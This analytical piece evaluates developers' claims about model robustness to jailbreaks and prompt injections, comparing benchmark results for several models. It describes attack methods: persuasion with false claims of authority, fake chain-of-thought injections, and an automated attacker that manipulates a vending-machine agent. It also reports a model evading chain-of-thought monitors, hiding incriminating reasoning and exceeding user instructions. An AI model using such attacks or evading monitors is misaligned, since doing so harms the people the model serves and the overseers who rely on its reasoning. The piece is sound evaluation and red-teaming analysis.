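The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of flagged attempts and the most lenient 66.5%, so the strictest judge largely determines the result under the five-vote rule.

Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts by hand on a large scale, but AI4I read a random sample of Fable 5.1's replies to persuasion that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened like a refusal or educational material and then supplied what the attacker had asked for, so a person who checked only the opening lines would have wrongly overruled the panel.

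### The model or the attacker?

In the tables, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded more often than attacks on Fable 5, but the change of model may not have been the cause, because AI4I also changed the attacker. It attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a modified version of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Fable 5.1 with a modified version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 does not have this problem, because both faced the same attacker.

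Each model received thousands of requests, so sampling error is negligible compared with the possible effect of a better attacker. AI4I acknowledges this problem and defends only the direction of the change, not its size. It gives three reasons to think that a better attacker cannot explain the whole change.

The weakest is that the two attackers are similar in size and ancestry. Size is a poor guide to skill, because newer models often outperform larger, older ones. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of an attacker model with a target model, using four attack methods that included tree search and persuasion. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The link was strongest for social-science questions, such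 as those on psychology. If the newer Qwen model does better on those questions, it may well be more persuasive.

AI4I also argues that a stronger attacker should raise the ASR by roughly the same factor in every family, but it reports a 16-fold gap for persuasion and a gap of "exactly zero" among answered attempts for tree search. Neither figure matches its own tables, where the persuasion gap is about 18-fold and the tree-search rates among answered attempts are 9.74% and 12.07%.

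The corrected figures still show a large contrast between the families, but greater attacker skill need not help every method equally. Panfilov and colleagues found that success rose more steeply with capability for the stronger methods. In their tests, tree search was stronger than persuasion overall, so a better attacker should have gained more from tree search. AI4I found the opposite, which supports its conclusion even though it wrongly assumed a uniform effect.

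In the median trend that Panfilov and colleagues fitted, the odds of a successful attack on a given target are proportional to the attacker's odds of answering an exam question correctly, raised to the power 1.73. Suppose the old attacker scored 70% on the exam. By a rough calculation, the new attacker would have to score about 77% to raise the ASR for tree search from 5.02% to 8.75% against an unchanged target, and about 93% to raise the ASR for persuasion from 0.42% to 7.63%.

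A later version of Qwen could plausibly improve on an earlier one by seven points, but a 23-point improvement seems unlikely. On this estimate, the attacker could account for the whole increase under tree search but probably not for all of the increase under persuasion. The estimate is crude because the trend comes from older models and from the best of up to 25 attempts. The attacker's skill could matter more with only one attempt per request, as in AI4I's persuasion test.

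AI4I's remaining argument is that a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer, yet attack successes on child safety fell under tree search. This shows that something other than the attacker's general strength changed in that category. It doesn't limit how much the attacker could have contributed to the results in other categories, because Fable 5.1 could have had better child safety training and also faced a stronger attacker. An attacker that is stronger on average can also be weaker on one topic, for example if it still sometimes refuses to write about children.

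The child-safety result has another weakness. The attacker model also acted as the scorer in the tree search against Fable 5.1, but nowhere else in the study. The panel reviews only the replies that the scorer flags, so if this scorer missed more harmful replies about children, the number of successes would fall even if the target behaved the same. Successes on child safety rose under persuasion, where the scorer stayed the same.

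Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed, swapped the model that scored replies during iterative refinement, and found that success within 25 attempts hardly changed. That result does not remove this worry for AI4I, because their separate judge assessed every reply regardless of its score, while AI4I's panel never sees the replies that its scorer did not flag. AI4I could test for the problem by sending the panel a random sample of unflagged replies from each tree search.

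Other evidence makes a real regression more plausible. Before release, Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 mishandled single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

### The missing run

Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the matter. AI4I identifies this test but says it has not run it. For tree search, the new run would also need the scorer used against Fable 5.1.

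A much simpler test would be enough for persuasion. The attacker in that family never sees the target's replies, so the prompts it wrote for Fable 5.1 would have suited Fable 5 equally well. AI4I could take 500 of them at random from its logs and send them to Fable 5 unchanged. About 2 should succeed if the attacker made no difference, and about 38 if the attacker explains the whole gap.

Fable 5 has changed since AI4I first tested it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, so the model's filters may now be different. Sending the same prompts to both Fable models in the same week would be safer. AI4I could also run the old attacker, whose parameters it already has, against Fable 5.1.

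None of these runs would show how the models perform inside a finished product. AI4I did not model production safeguards such as an operator's system prompt, output filters and abuse monitoring, which it expects to reduce the number of successful attacks. These safeguards could also change the models' ranking, since a protective prompt may help one model much more than another. A firm choosing among the three models could add its own system prompt and filters to the persuasion test, which needs only one call to the target model per request.

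## Judging a developer's claim that its new model is the most robust

AI4I published enough detail for an outsider to recheck its ranking, but most people who choose a model start from a sentence in the developer's release documents. In July 2026 Anthropic called Opus 5 its "most robust Opus-class model to date" for coding, tool use, screen control and browsing. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described Astra as the company's most robust frontier model so far in two kinds of jailbreak test. Both claims may well be true, but a buyer can easily read more into them than the tests support.

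### Five questions to ask

A reader can check such a claim in this order:

1. Which attacks did the developer use? The answer should cover who wrote them, which models the writers were trying to break, whether the attacks were jailbreaks or injections, and how many attempts each goal got.
2. What is the baseline? The developer should have rerun the predecessor on the same test. "Opus-class" also limits the claim to one product line, so a model from another line may do better.
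3. Which safeguards were on, and were they on for both models?
4. Did the developer train the new model on attacks from the same source as the test?
5. What got worse?

The answers are often in captions and footnotes. OpenAI, for instance, warns in its system cards that its figures for older models may come from versions newer than those it launched. If OpenAI has improved the predecessor since its release, the comparison measures what a customer gains by switching now, which may be less than the difference between the two models at launch.

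Cards also change after publication. OpenAI added its main injection test to the GPT-5.6 card 25 days after the card came out, and corrected some of Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the health test. Anyone who quotes a card should note the version's date.

### Opus 4.5 and the benchmark that Anthropic retired

Anthropic announced Opus 4.5 as a new standard in robustness to prompt injection, and added that injection was "far from a solved problem". The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded within ten attempts 33.6% of the time, and within 100 attempts 63% of the time. Rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

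Anthropic could fairly claim that Opus 4.5 led its rivals on this test. But a buyer who saw only the 4.7% success rate for a single attempt would not have known that an attacker with 100 tries usually succeeds.

If every scenario had the same single-attempt rate of 4.7%, the formula for K attempts would give 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rate within 100 attempts was only 63%, so Opus 4.5 must have been almost unbreakable in some scenarios and weak in others. An operator would need the results for each scenario to know which kind its own product resembles.

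Anthropic has since retired this benchmark, called Agent Red Teaming (ART), because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Its replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Competition participants attacked leading models in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools or control of a computer screen. They tried to make the models do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked on many of the target models.

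Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7% on the old benchmark isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 0.2% on the new one, so the two figures don't show that Claude models became more than 20 times as robust. The scenarios and attacks are different, and only the new benchmark covers screen control. The attacks were also selected differently. Keeping attacks that transfer between models removes the ones that exploit a peculiarity of a single model, which may be the most effective ones against it. The old test also went up to 100 attempts, while the new one stops at 15.

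Someone could roughly link the two benchmarks by testing Opus 4.5 against the new attacks. Until then, each benchmark can only be used to compare models tested on it.

A developer that picks its own replacement benchmark could pick one that makes its next model look good. This is less of a worry here because Anthropic switched benchmarks when it released Sonnet 5, before Opus 5 came out, and it also ran Opus 4.8 on the new attacks.

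### Opus 5 against Opus 4.8

On the new benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 5.5%. The comparison is sound in its baseline and settings. Both models came out after Gray Swan had collected the attacks in early 2026, so neither was a target in the competition, and Anthropic tested both with thinking on and without additional safeguards.

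This result rests on very little data, however. If Anthropic ran each of the 1,130 attacks once, 0.2% is about two successes and 0.5% is about six. The rates within 15 attempts are no more reliable. OpenAI averages its version of this test over scenarios, and if Anthropic does the same over the 28 here, a single scenario going from always broken to never broken would produce a difference of about 3.5 points. The result favours Opus 5, but a reader can't tell whether the improvement is general or confined to one or two scenarios.

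Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The Decoder reproduces a chart in which they score 2.6% and 2.8% within 15 attempts. This 0.2-point difference helps show how small Opus 5's 0.6-point lead over Mythos 5 is.

Anthropic's other tests are much better evidence that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8. The table gives the results with thinking on and, except in the last row, without safeguards.

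| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPI benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Coding, share of attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% |
| Coding, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Screen control, share of attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% |
| Browser, share of attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% |
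| Browser, scenarios broken within 10 attempts | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 9 of 129 | 71 of 129 |
| Browser with auto mode, scenarios broken | 1 of 129 | 0 of 129 | 0 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the browser, the number of broken scenarios fell from 81 to 11, too large a drop to be due to chance. In coding, the share of successful attempts fell more than 12-fold, although an attacker with 200 attempts could still break about a third of the scenarios. The screen-control result is weaker evidence, because the test has only 14 scenarios and all the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one of them.

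The attacks may have favoured Opus 5 somewhat. In the coding tests, Anthropic trained the attacker on an earlier set of models and used it on the newer ones. In the browser tests, the results for Opus 4.8 are the same as in that model's own card, so Anthropic probably replayed the attacks that red-teamers had developed on Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 is more closely related to Opus 4.7 than Opus 5 is, and may share more of its weak points. That can't fully explain the results, though, because Mythos 5 belongs to another product line and still failed in 29.7% of attempts.

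Nobody had yet run the opposite test, in which people look for weaknesses in Opus 5 itself. Anthropic had reported such results for earlier models from a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. The Opus 5 bounty was still being set up when Anthropic published the model's card.

### The zero in the browser

Anthropic reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. According to The Decoder, this holds only with auto mode, a set of safeguards in products such as Claude Cowork. With auto mode on, an attack has to get past probes that flag suspected injections and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before the model carries them out.

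With auto mode on, three of the four models in the table had no failures and the fourth had one. The effect is clearest for Mythos 5, where attacks succeeded in 71 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Opus 5's lack of failures is therefore mainly due to auto mode.

The same row also weakens the case that the product improved between the two Opus models. Opus 4.8 failed in five of the 129 scenarios with the safeguards described in its own system card, but in only one when rerun with auto mode. The newer model failed in none with the same safeguards, and a difference of one scenario is no evidence that the models differ. By the rule of three, zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

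The right conclusion for a buyer depends on the product. On these results, a firm that uses Claude Cowork with auto mode has little reason to prefer Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, but a firm that builds its own browser agent without comparable safeguards has a very good reason to prefer it. Sonnet 5 did even better than Opus 5 in that setting.

If red-teamers wrote the attacks against Opus 4.7, they were probably not trying to get past auto mode either. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the filters they studied by adapting their attacks to them, so attackers should have time to work on auto mode before anyone relies on the zero.

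### Comparisons with other firms' models

Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 beat every rival on the IPI benchmark. The best rival, Meta's Muse Spark, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, had a rate of 20.0%.

Anthropic controlled this comparison less closely than the one between its own models. It tested Claude models without additional safeguards, but it could reach competitors' models only through public endpoints, which may have had safeguards. If they did, those models had an advantage and the test understates Opus 5's lead. Extended thinking was on for every model, but the setting may not produce the same amount of reasoning in each company's models.

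Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was at a clear disadvantage to the other models because participants in the competition had attacked it directly, and the final set contains attacks they developed against it. Anthropic warns that Gemini's result isn't directly comparable with the others.

Anthropic also chose the settings and published the ranking, and it sells the top-ranked model. But different settings are unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. OpenAI's own card puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 27.0% on a larger set of Gray Swan's attacks, which roughly agrees with Anthropic's figures, so Anthropic evidently did not make Sol look unusually weak.

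### Most robust at what?

Before Opus 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. Mythos 5 later failed in 29.7% of browser attempts, about 32 times Sonnet 5's rate, so the benchmark would have been a poor basis for choosing it as a browser agent. Sonnet 5 had the worst result of the four Claude models on the IPI benchmark but the best in the browser and in coding.

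Sonnet 5's robustness may make it less helpful with legitimate work. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code it refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. In the later test for the Opus 5 card, Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious requests and helped with 91.55% of sensitive but permitted ones. Opus 5 refused slightly fewer malicious requests (89.00%) but helped with 99.82% of the permitted ones. A company that tests its own networks for weaknesses might therefore prefer Opus 5, regardless of the injection results.

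Opus 5 got worse in smaller ways. Anthropic found that its refusals tend to be longer and better argued than those of Opus 4.8, and that the extra length sometimes gave away useful detail. In one case the model declined to help with coordinated fake posts on social media, but its explanation could have taught a user how platforms detect such posts. The remaining failures were concentrated in requests presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. A judge that checks only whether the model refused would miss the detail given away in refusals, and a test of prompt injections would miss both problems.

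The kind of attack matters even more with Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, is its most robust model on the IPI benchmark, but in AI4I's tests, jailbreaks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. These results are compatible because the benchmark tests prompt injections, while AI4I tested jailbreaks.

Anthropic's own tests show signs of the weakness that AI4I found. Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and more often accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify. A false claim of authority is one of the persuasion techniques in AI4I's test, where Fable 5.1 did especially badly. A link between the two sets of results is plausible, but neither company has tested it.

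Anthropic also states that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the highest class on its severity scale, for Fable 5.1. The claim covers the whole system, including the filters, and could be true even if many less serious jailbreaks exist. Results for these models can't be assumed to hold for Opus 5.5, which needs its own tests because Mitra's results for Gemma showed how far robustness can fall from one generation to the next.

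### An attacker that also trains the model

OpenAI's claim for GPT-5.6 raises the question of who supplied the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs after the initial stage. The company trained it by self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve by competing:

1. OpenAI sets up a scenario, such as an assistant that reads email. It specifies which part GPT-Red can control, perhaps the body of one message, and what counts as a successful attack.
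2. GPT-Red writes an injection, sees how the defending model responds and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if it causes a real failure. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes its original task.
4. Training adjusts both sides towards whatever earned rewards. As the defenders get better, only new or stronger attacks still pay off for GPT-Red.

By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then froze GPT-Red and trained GPT-5.6 on its injections, a method called adversarial training. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to every production model since GPT-5.3.

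OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the operator's instructions. It also reports that, on its hardest benchmark of direct injections, Sol had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best production model of four months earlier. OpenAI doesn't name the earlier model in its announcement, but The Hacker News (2026) identifies it as GPT-5.5.

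A sixfold reduction can mean a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, and an operator would treat those very differently. The claim is useful only if the developer also gives both rates and names the older model.

The 0.05% rate is a strong result for what it measures. Sol was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and now resists nearly all of them. OpenAI calculated the rate on environments held out of training, so Sol can't simply have memorised the scenarios. But GPT-Red was the attacker in both the training and the test, so if it tends not to generate some kind of attack, neither will have covered it.

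The order of events also favoured the defender. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to a finished defence. In OpenAI's test, GPT-Red finished its training first, and GPT-5.6 then learned from its attacks. GPT-Red can still revise an injection during a test, but OpenAI doesn't report training it further against Sol. The obvious next experiment is to do so and measure how quickly the failure rate rises. OpenAI has some reason to expect a rise, because self-play has kept finding new attacks that break existing models.

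The average can also hide weak spots. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a family of injections, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", that succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI says the rate for Sol is below 10%. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI already knew about these attacks, and a rate just under 10% would still be nearly 200 times the average of 0.05%.

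### How good GPT-Red is as an attacker

A low failure rate means more if the attacker is strong, and OpenAI offers evidence that GPT-Red is. It rebuilt a set of injection scenarios from an earlier public competition and had both people and GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%. None of the scenarios or goals came from GPT-Red's training.

The comparison shows that GPT-Red's skill carries over to unfamiliar scenarios. It is weaker evidence that software now beats people, because the result depends on each side's skill, time and number of attempts. People also collectively did better than an automated search in Nasr and colleagues' competition. The 84% figure is for GPT-5.1, an old model by July 2026, so it isn't direct evidence of Sol's robustness.

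GPT-Red also succeeded against a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave it a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. In another test, with ten held-out scenarios, it stole data from a coding agent more often than an ordinary GPT-5.5 prompted to attack, and used less text.

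### What other attackers found

Tests in which the attacks came from elsewhere, or arrived by another route, give a much less favourable picture of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, also used in training | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Strategies from OpenAI's internal red-teaming | Similar to GPT-5.5 |
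| Indirect injections, within 15 attempts | People in Gray Swan's competition | 20.0%, against 20.8% for GPT-5.5 |

TechRepublic pointed out that Sol's failure rates were higher when attacks came through tools and outside content. The Gray Swan result is the most informative because OpenAI's training did not produce the attacks used in that test. Sol's 0.8-point advantage over GPT-5.5 there is far too small to establish an improvement.

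This doesn't refute the sixfold claim, which OpenAI made about direct injections. The Gray Swan test used indirect ones, and Anthropic, a competitor, ran it. But OpenAI also described Sol more generally as its "most robust model to prompt injections to date". A customer whose agent reads web pages or email would probably have expected an improvement of more than 0.8 points from that description.

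The jailbreak result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI calls the result directional because the company was still changing the test. It suggests that training against injections did little to help the model resist jailbreaks. The results for Fable 5.1 showed the same separation between the two kinds of resistance.

The card also reports a test of injections placed in search results and the results of function calls. Resistance rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 56.8% for GPT-5.2, 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no score for GPT-5.5, the immediate predecessor, so a reader can't tell how much of the last rise came with GPT-5.6. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 94.6%, higher than Sol, the flagship.

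### OpenAI's answer on capability and refusals

OpenAI considered whether Sol might resist injections only because it is less capable or refuses more. It says it checked general abilities and ran targeted tests of over-refusal. It found that normal capabilities were unaffected, and concludes that the gains came from better resistance to malicious instructions.

The training design makes the reply more credible, because the defender earned reward for finishing the original task as well as for resisting the attack. A model that refused everything would therefore have done badly. Operators would still find both models' refusal rates on harmless tasks more useful than a general assurance, especially for tasks where a legitimate document contains instructions.

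The reply also covers only the model, not the filters around it. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can get in the way of legitimate users. Those users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A security team may therefore have more requests blocked after the upgrade even if the model itself refuses no more often.

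In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though OpenAI describes the rates as low. This matters when comparing robustness because a model that exceeds its instructions can do damage without any attacker.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is significantly more robust than its predecessors to jailbreaks and prompt injections. The evidence is better than for GPT-5.6 because more of it comes from attackers that were not involved in training.

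OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, and ran the models without the filters it uses in production. Astra refused more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts came from attacker models, including GPT-Red, that had been told to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI warns that those earlier models' low scores were to be expected. This is the selection problem again, so the gap between Astra and Sol overstates the difference in robustness.

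Half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker, which OpenAI had not used to produce training data. These prompts test whether Astra learned to resist more than the habits of the attacker it was trained against. But the held-out attacker had also tried to break older models, so the prompt set is still biased against them. The held-out half is most useful when scored separately. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 99% of the familiar attacker's prompts and 79% of the held-out attacker's would score 89% overall, which would hide its weakness against the held-out attacker.

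The multi-turn test is more convincing. Its attackers change strategy in response to the model's answers, and Astra gets credit at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. OpenAI says these attackers were held out and are quite different from those used in training. Astra improved on earlier models on this test, whereas Sol had only matched GPT-5.5 on a test of the same kind.

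For indirect injections, the source of the attacks again affects the size of the improvement. On GPT-Red's attacks, average resistance per attempt rose from 96.23%, presumably for Sol, to 99.79% for Astra. In terms of failures, that is a fall from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of 18. (Sol's 3.77% is also about 75 times its failure rate on direct injections, so the 0.05% was never a guide to how agents would fare.)

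On 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks, the rate of success within 15 attempts fell by a factor of about three, from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The different units explain little of the difference between the two tests' results. If all scenarios were equally hard, those rates would be equivalent to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a factor of between three and four. Astra is clearly better than Sol on both tests, but the improvement is several times larger against the attacker used in Astra's training.

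OpenAI says Astra had safeguards enabled in Gray Swan's test. If Sol ran without the same safeguards, they account for part of the improvement, and a firm that uses Astra without them should expect a rate higher than 8.5%.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable because the attack sets differ, although both figures come from Gray Swan and both allow 15 attempts. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from early 2026, and OpenAI used 1,810, including some from April. GPT-5.6 Sol faced both sets, and its rate was 20.0% on the smaller and 27.0% on the larger. The larger set may be harder, or the two companies may have run Sol differently.

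Sol can serve as a rough common reference. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on one set, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's on the other. This suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better than Astra, even without safeguards. But the ratios might not hold on the other set, and a rate of 2.0% rests on few successes, as Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 showed. Running both models on the same 1,810 attacks, with matched safeguards, would be a far better test.

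OpenAI reports improvements for Astra on most of its safety measures, including fewer unnecessary refusals. The main exception is how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Astra has more control over this text than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In deliberately adversarial tests, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when instructed to, though it broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. An operator that relies on reading the model's reasoning may find successful injections harder to notice with Astra, although fewer injections should succeed.

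## Stating which model is most robust

OpenAI and Anthropic at least named a kind of attack in their claims about Astra and Opus 5. On its own, "most robust" can mean at least six different things, and two models can rank differently depending on which meaning a tester chooses.

### Six meanings and the decisions they serve

| "Most robust" means | Who needs this ranking |
|---|---|
| Lowest average ASR over a stated mix of attacks | An operator that knows which attacks it receives and wants fewer incidents overall |
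| Lowest ASR in the model's worst attack family | An operator whose attackers will look for the weak point and keep using it |
| Fewest goals broken by any attack in the set | A developer or institute that cannot accept even one success on a goal, by any method |
| Highest cost to a reliable break | A government or developer that wants to know which attackers the safeguards will stop |
| Best score after hardening | A firm that will run the model behind its own prompt and filters |
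| Largest gain from hardening | A firm deciding whether hardening is worth paying for |

A firm that hardens its models should compare their final scores rather than how much each score rose. A model that rises from 20 to 80 gains six times as much as one that rises from 85 to 95, but the model at 95 is the better choice. SPLX found its widest gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the scores after hardening.

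MLCommons, the industry consortium behind Maple and colleagues' benchmark, proposed a related measure, the Resilience Gap, in an earlier version. It is the drop in the share of safe answers when testers disguise their requests. A small gap can mislead in the same way. A model that answers 99% of plain requests and 90% of disguised ones safely has a gap of 9 points. A model that answers 70% and 68% safely has a gap of 2 points, although it gives unsafe answers to disguised requests more than three times as often.

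All of these rankings are meaningful only if the models are equally useful, since a model that refused everything would rank first in most of them. A buyer can set usefulness requirements, such as completing at least 90% of ordinary tasks and refusing no more than 3% of harmless requests that look odd, and rank only the models that meet them.

### When the average and the worst family disagree

In an invented test, the predecessor is equally weak against three attack families, while the successor is strong against two and weak against one.

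| | Role-play | Encoding | Persuasion | Equal-weight average | Worst family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Successor | 1% | 1% | 12% | 4.7% | 12% |

The successor has the lower average and the predecessor has the better worst family. A developer could truthfully call either model the more robust.

The average also depends on the mix of attacks. If persuasion makes up a share w of all attacks, the successor's average ASR is

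1% × (1 − w) + 12% × w = 1% + 11% × w.

The predecessor's average is 6% whatever the mix. The two models are equal when persuasion's share, w, is 5/11, or about 45%, and the successor is worse above that. Equal weights put persuasion at a third, which is below the threshold, but that share comes from the tester's decision to count three families and treat them alike, not from anything about the attacks.

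An operator can take the weights from its own logs, though those show what attackers did to the old model. If persuasion was 20% of past attacks, the operator would predict an average of 3.2% for the successor. If attackers then notice that persuasion works and use it half the time, the average rises to 6.5%. An operator can allow for this by using the worst-family rate, which is the right figure if attackers will find the weak point. That rate is too pessimistic if they mostly paste in attacks they find online.

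The table doesn't show which goals each attack family broke, so we can't use it to count the goals broken by at least one attack. Suppose each family makes one attempt at each of the same 100 goals. If all three families break the same six goals on the predecessor, the total is 6, and if they all break different ones, it is 18. The successor's total is between 12 and 14. The predecessor therefore has fewer broken goals than the successor if its failures overlap completely, but more if they don't overlap at all. If the families' successes were independent, the expected totals would be about 17 for the predecessor and 14 for the successor.

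The cheapest attack also depends on the price of each attempt. If every attempt costs $1 and every goal is equally hard, an attacker spends an average of about $17 per success against the predecessor, using role-play, and about $8 against the successor, using persuasion. If a persuasion attempt costs $3 because another model has to write it, the successor's figure rises to $25. Role-play still costs $1, so the predecessor's figure stays at $17 and the successor becomes the more expensive model to break.

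### Dominance

A ranking of two models holds under any choice of weights only when one model dominates the other, meaning that its ASR is no higher in any family and lower in at least one. The dominant model's average is then no higher whatever the weights, because no family adds more to its average than to the other model's. If a model is worse in even one family, a tester can reverse the ranking by giving that family enough weight.

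Neither model dominates in the invented test. If the developer cut the successor's persuasion rate from 12% to 5%, the successor would dominate, and the ranking would not depend on the mix.

Real results often don't show such clear dominance. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 but not against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did worse in some of the other four domains, so neither version dominates. In AI4I's matched test, Fable 5 dominates the other two models when results are split by attack family, but not when they are split by category of request, because it did worst of the three on misinformation.

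Whether one model dominates also depends on how the attacks are divided into families. Merging all three families in the example would give one ASR per model, 4.7% for the successor and 6% for the predecessor, and the successor would appear to dominate. With a very fine division, random error will hide almost any real dominance. If a test of ten families has a 90% chance of putting the models in the right order in each, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. It is more practical to set a tolerance in advance, such as "no more than one point worse in any of the ten families", and check that the margin of error in each family supports the claim.

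The same table can include a column for over-refusal. OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" for Astra, meaning that it does better on one measure without doing worse on another. The two measures are safe answers to unsafe requests and unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. Such a result is more useful to a buyer than a lower ASR alone, because a model can't achieve it just by refusing more often.

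### Attacks that nobody has tried

Dominance holds only for the attack families tested. If a fourth family succeeds 30% of the time against the successor and 5% against the predecessor, the successor no longer dominates, even though every earlier result is still correct.

Testing more attacks from the same families narrows the margin of error on the rates already measured, but two models can give identical answers to every attack in a test and still differ on one outside it. No finite test can rule that out, because attackers can always write a kind of text that the testers didn't think of.

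Even the known techniques combine into more attacks than anyone can run. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as a persona, a fake document or an encoding, and calculated that these form more than 100 million valid combinations. They ran 1,500, including 1,000 drawn at random. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, then by the rule of three up to 0.3% of all the combinations could still work, or roughly 300,000 attacks.

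A buyer can't assume that a smarter model will cope with new attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The science score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

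Researchers working on image classifiers faced the same difficulty years earlier. As Nasr and colleagues recount, defences against adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them) kept falling to variants of known attacks. Simple programs that needed little computation broke these defences far better than people could. Researchers gathered strong attacks into standard suites, of which Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) became the best known. A classifier got credit for an image only if it withstood every attack in the suite, much as a red-teaming goal can be counted as broken if any attack achieves it. Other researchers tested classifiers on kinds of distortion that were not in their training data, and found that robustness to one kind often did not carry over to another.

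A standard suite covers a smaller share of the possible attacks on language models than on image classifiers. Testers of image classifiers usually limit how much an attack may change the picture, whereas a jailbreak can be any text. Nasr and colleagues also consider automated attacks on language models slow and expensive.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend. Timm and colleagues sent several hundred thousand prompts to four current flagship models. They ran 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had assembled from the same building blocks. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and those that passed again on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack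 that succeeded on more than three quarters of the 72 counted as universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For the two weaker models, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak is the amount spent on random attacks divided by the number found. Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini 3.1 Pro among the random attacks, but only 1.7 times as many among the expert ones. Gemini's advantage is therefore smaller against better attackers, which a single dollar figure doesn't show.

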